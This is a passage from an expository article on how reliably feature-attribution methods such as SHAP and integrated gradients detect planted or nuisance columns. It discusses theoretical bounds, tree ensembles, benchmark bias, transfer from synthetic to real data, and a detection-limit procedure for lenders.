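The bound concerns worst-case models, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the credits could be used to identify the features that made the output vary most. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients at nearby points) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

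The experiment tests small changes, while SHAP compares a row with the whole background, so a poor result partly reflects that mismatch. The nuisance-feature test usually checks whether the model uses the column *anywhere*. If the model ignores the column, the column's exact marginal Shapley value is zero on every row, so a nonzero value proves that the model uses it somewhere. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the column, as the third model in the table shows.

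Averaging over many rows doesn't entirely close this gap. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function on data that lie on a ring. The function clearly depends on both columns, yet the marginal SHAP value of one column is zero at every data point. Marginal SHAP also evaluates the function away from the ring, and they chose its values there to cancel that column's credit. If Merrill and colleagues did rescale the moons onto a circle, their data allowed the same kind of cancellation.

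The remedy is to shuffle every column independently and compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, also using them as the background. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are *d* columns, and the average absolute credit of one column is at most *e*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that some function that ignores the column then matches the model with a mean squared error below *d*²*e* on the shuffled distribution. For three columns and a credit of 0.001, the mean squared error is below 0.009, so the root-mean-square error is below about 0.095. For twenty columns and the same credit, the bound is 0.4, which is uninformative because a constant output of 0.5 always has a squared error of at most 0.25.

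Tree ensembles need separate treatment because their predictions change in steps, while the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues requires straight-line pieces. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) provides a result for trees. It defines an explanation as informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other rows that the model's prediction for the explained row had left possible. By this definition, interventional SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth.

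The SHAP values for a row depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with the row. A tree of unlimited depth can put any finite number of other points in separate tiny leaves, give them any predictions and keep the SHAP values unchanged. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, so once the explained row and 63 other points each take one, no leaves remain for adjusting the SHAP values.

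Merrill and colleagues used 25 trees of depth 6, whose sum is equivalent to one tree with a depth of at most 150. This limit is so loose that the argument about using up the leaves would need about 10⁴⁵ points. The theorem therefore offers little practical reassurance about ordinary boosted models, even though they fall under its favourable case.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations of trees of unlimited depth remain uninformative for any finite number of explained rows. Their standard is strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. Given how training works, an explanation could still make some models much less likely than others, a question they leave to future research. They regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

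To find out only whether a model responds to a feature, one can vary the feature and run the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to detect a 1% change in the output as the feature moves by up to 5%. If such a change exists, the output must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range, so eleven random tries have a more than 90% chance of finding a difference. Searching ten features at once is harder, because the change may appear only for certain combinations of values. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that this search takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to reach over 90% sensitivity and perfect specificity.

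Trees have no such limit on how fast their output can change, but 25 trees of depth 6 have at most 1,575 thresholds on any column. Testing one value in each interval the thresholds create takes at most 1,576 evaluations per row and shows exactly whether changing that column alone can change the output. Attribution is still useful for dividing an output among several columns, but it is an indirect way to answer a yes-or-no question about one of them.

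### From planted columns to real data

The most obvious difference between a planted column and a real problem is that someone knows the planted column is there. Zhou and colleagues point out that one can check a known artefact by comparing the model's predictions with and without it, which requires no attribution method. Auditors use attributions to find artefacts they haven't thought of, and no one can directly test on natural data how well attributions do this.

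Adebayo and colleagues studied users who don't know which artefact to look for. They found that feature attribution, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training examples were all ineffective in that setting. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, suggests that some explanations may detect unknown artefacts, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation. The disagreement matters less for tables because their columns have names, though a name helps only if the auditor recognises the column as a proxy.

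Real columns depend on one another in ways that a planted column usually doesn't. An experimenter can make the planted column independent of the other columns within each class, but an applicant's postcode is related to income, rent and job history. People can then disagree about how much credit the postcode should get, and so about what counts as an error. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) studies heat maps for image classifiers, using images of geometric shapes placed on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. These backgrounds reveal nothing about the class, so crediting them is a mistake. In the photograph collection ImageNet, many classes often appear with particular backgrounds, so crediting the background could be correct.

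Having many weak columns also makes it hard to carry a threshold on credit share from one table to another. Consider an additive model with one strong column, whose average absolute credit is 1, and 200 weak, independent columns with an average of 0.02 each. The weak columns' absolute credits add up to 4 on average, so the strong column gets 20% of the total. If the weak credits are normally distributed around zero, they mostly cancel on a typical row, and their sum has an average absolute value of only 0.28. Treating the 200 columns as one group would therefore raise the strong column's share to 78%. A threshold of, for example, 30% that works on the two-moons table would miss the strong column if the weak columns were counted separately.

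The people who design a method often design its test too. *AGOP-IxG* presents both a new method and a benchmark on which that method gives noise the least credit, and Merrill and colleagues also tested their own method. Neither paper gives evidence of unfair tuning, but even a modest search can produce a large advantage by luck. If 20 equally good versions of a method were each scored on separate data with a standard error of 0.065 (the earlier estimate for an average of five runs in the 50-column test), the best score would exceed the average by about 0.12 in AUC. A fairer comparison would fix the settings before someone else generates new data.

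Recent papers discuss whether findings on synthetic data transfer to real tasks more than they measure it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) introduces synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts and then derive the label from them. The researchers expect a finding to transfer when the real task shares the mechanism behind it. For example, some of their results depend on a rule that requires many conditions to hold at once, so they expect the same results in document checking. They also warn that absolute accuracies may be lower on real data than on their benchmarks.

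This rule also makes sense for tree ensembles. Trees favour noise columns with many distinct values because of how they search for splits, and that search works the same way on any dataset. The preference should therefore transfer to other datasets, and the passenger ID in Loecher's Titanic example suggests that it does. There is no similar reason to expect a figure such as "2% of the credit" to transfer, because it depends on the number of columns, the strength of the signal and the size of the leaves.

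The closest thing to a direct comparison between synthetic and real data is small but discouraging. The method in *AGOP-IxG* ranked first of five on synthetic tables but on neither of the two real datasets. The real-data test used a different score, so the change in ranking may not come from the data alone. A proper study would use one score to rank the same methods on synthetic tables and on many real tables with planted columns. One or two tables would not be enough, because two unrelated rankings of five methods will match exactly, or differ only by swapping two adjacent methods, in 1 case out of 24.

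### A dry run before the real model

These limits weaken the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a well-checked failure. Suppose a column determines every prediction, and the experimenter has proved that the model uses it. If an attribution method meant to describe the model can't find that column, there is little reason to trust the method with a subtler one in the same kind of model. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a dry run on a model that is certain to use a known feature. They treat their requirements, such as giving no credit to features that the model completely ignores, as necessary conditions for any method, however it defines credit.

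The test also takes little effort, and it can catch mistakes unrelated to theory. Lee and colleagues found the fault in their software library with a network small enough to write by hand. They justify using artificial data by arguing that real datasets rarely allow such control. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add that removing a feature from natural data can create unrealistic inputs. A planted column reduces this problem because the experimenter knows how to draw new values for it.

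The main argument against relying on the test is that people may take a pass as certification that the method is reliable. *Measuring What Matters* names this as the chief risk of its own benchmarks and calls for validation on real data alongside them. A dry run also uses an altered model rather than the one that will make the decisions, and a method could describe the altered model well and the original badly.

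A detection limit, like those chemists establish for their instruments, would be more informative than a pass or a failure. To find one, a lender could plant a column in its own loan table, keep its usual columns and training settings, and lower the planted column's informativeness step by step. At each step it would train 25 models and count those in which the column's credit share exceeds the level that shuffled copies reach by chance. If the share exceeds that level in at least 24 of the 25 models at an AUC of 0.60 but in only 10 at 0.55, the method can probably detect a single column with an AUC of 0.60 in that table. The lender should then repeat the series with a planted column that correlates with income or rent, since a real proxy probably would, and use the higher of the two limits.
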